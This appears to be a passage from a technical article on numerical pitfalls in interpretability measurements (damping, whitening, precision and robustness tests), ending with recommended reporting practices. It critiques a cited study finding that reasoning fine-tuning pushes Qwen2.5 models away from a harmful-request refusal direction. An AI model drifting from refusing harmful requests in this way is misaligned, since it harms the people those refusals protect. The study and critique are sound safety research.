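| Damping λ | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
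| 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |

All these damping values are small compared with the largest eigenvalue, so a researcher could choose any of them as a routine precaution. The next table shows the test results for each value.

| Test | Result | Does it flag the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank count | 2, which is full rank | No |
| Condition number | 10,000, well within float32's limit of 17 million | No |
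| Covariance after whitening | Exactly the identity | No |
| Rerun in float64 | Still 0 | No |
| Perturbation at float32's rounding error | Cosine changes by less than 0.001 | No |
| Cutoff sweep | Cosine jumps from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Damping sweep | Cosine rises from 0 to 0.98 | Yes |
| Resampling 200 examples | Cosine varies by about ±0.14 | Partly |
| Planted data with a known cosine of 0 | Damping of 0.001 returns about 0.83 | Yes, it shows the bias from damping |

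The cutoff sweep gives only two answers because a relative cutoff above 0.0001 discards the second direction, which makes the vectors identical. The resampling figure assumes independent, normally distributed activations, for which the standard error of this cosine is about 1/√n with n samples, or 0.01 with 10,000. But the answer would still move to 0.33 if a different kind of text had twice the variance in the second direction, so the researcher should also test other kinds of text.

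Storing the covariance in a coarser format can change the result of the perturbation test. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, C has entries of 0.50005 and 0.49995. Bfloat16 rounds them all to 0.5, which makes the matrix singular. The Picard plot also gives a hint, because the components of a (1 and 0.01) fall no faster than the numbers whitening divides them by (also 1 and 0.01). After whitening, the small direction therefore counts as much as the large one.

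None of these tests can determine whether 0 or 0.9998 is the right answer, because that depends on how the model's later layers use the second coordinate. If they respond strongly to it, the small difference between a and b matters and the whitened result is more informative. If they ignore it, the ordinary cosine is a better guide.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, use a whitened cosine to compare a direction for correct reasoning with one for refusing harmful requests in two Qwen2.5 models. The cosine was consistently negative from the fourth or tenth layer onwards, depending on the model, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes the models slightly away from safe behaviour.

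The paper estimates the covariance from 600 activations and adds a damping of 0.001. The smaller model has a width of 2,048, so its estimated variance is zero in at least 1,449 directions, and the damping alone determines how whitening scales them. If the other directions have variances far above 0.001, whitening gives the most weight to directions in which the sample didn't vary. Varying the damping and using a larger sample would show whether the sign stays negative. The paper also has evidence that doesn't need whitening, since fine-tuning on reasoning moved the larger model's activations against the safety direction in every layer it focused on.

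### What to report

Most of these tests are routine in numerical computing or statistics, but few interpretability papers report them. The table separates established practice from proposals for interpretability.

| Item to report | Status |
|---|---|
| Number formats of the weights, activations and inversion | Established; *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* recommends it for small behavioural differences |
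| All singular values, κ and the sample size | Established |
| Cutoff or damping relative to the largest singular value, and the library version | Established; *SEAM* states its cutoff and records library versions |
| Backward error together with κ | Established for linear systems |
| Main result recomputed in float64 | Established |
| Main result on resampled documents | Established in statistics |
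| Main result across a range of cutoffs or damping values | Established for inverse problems, a proposal for interpretability |
| Main result after random changes at the size of storage errors | Established for testing software, a proposal for model weights; Zhu did it for activations |
| Result on a planted problem with the real spectrum | Established for testing algorithms, a proposal for interpretability |
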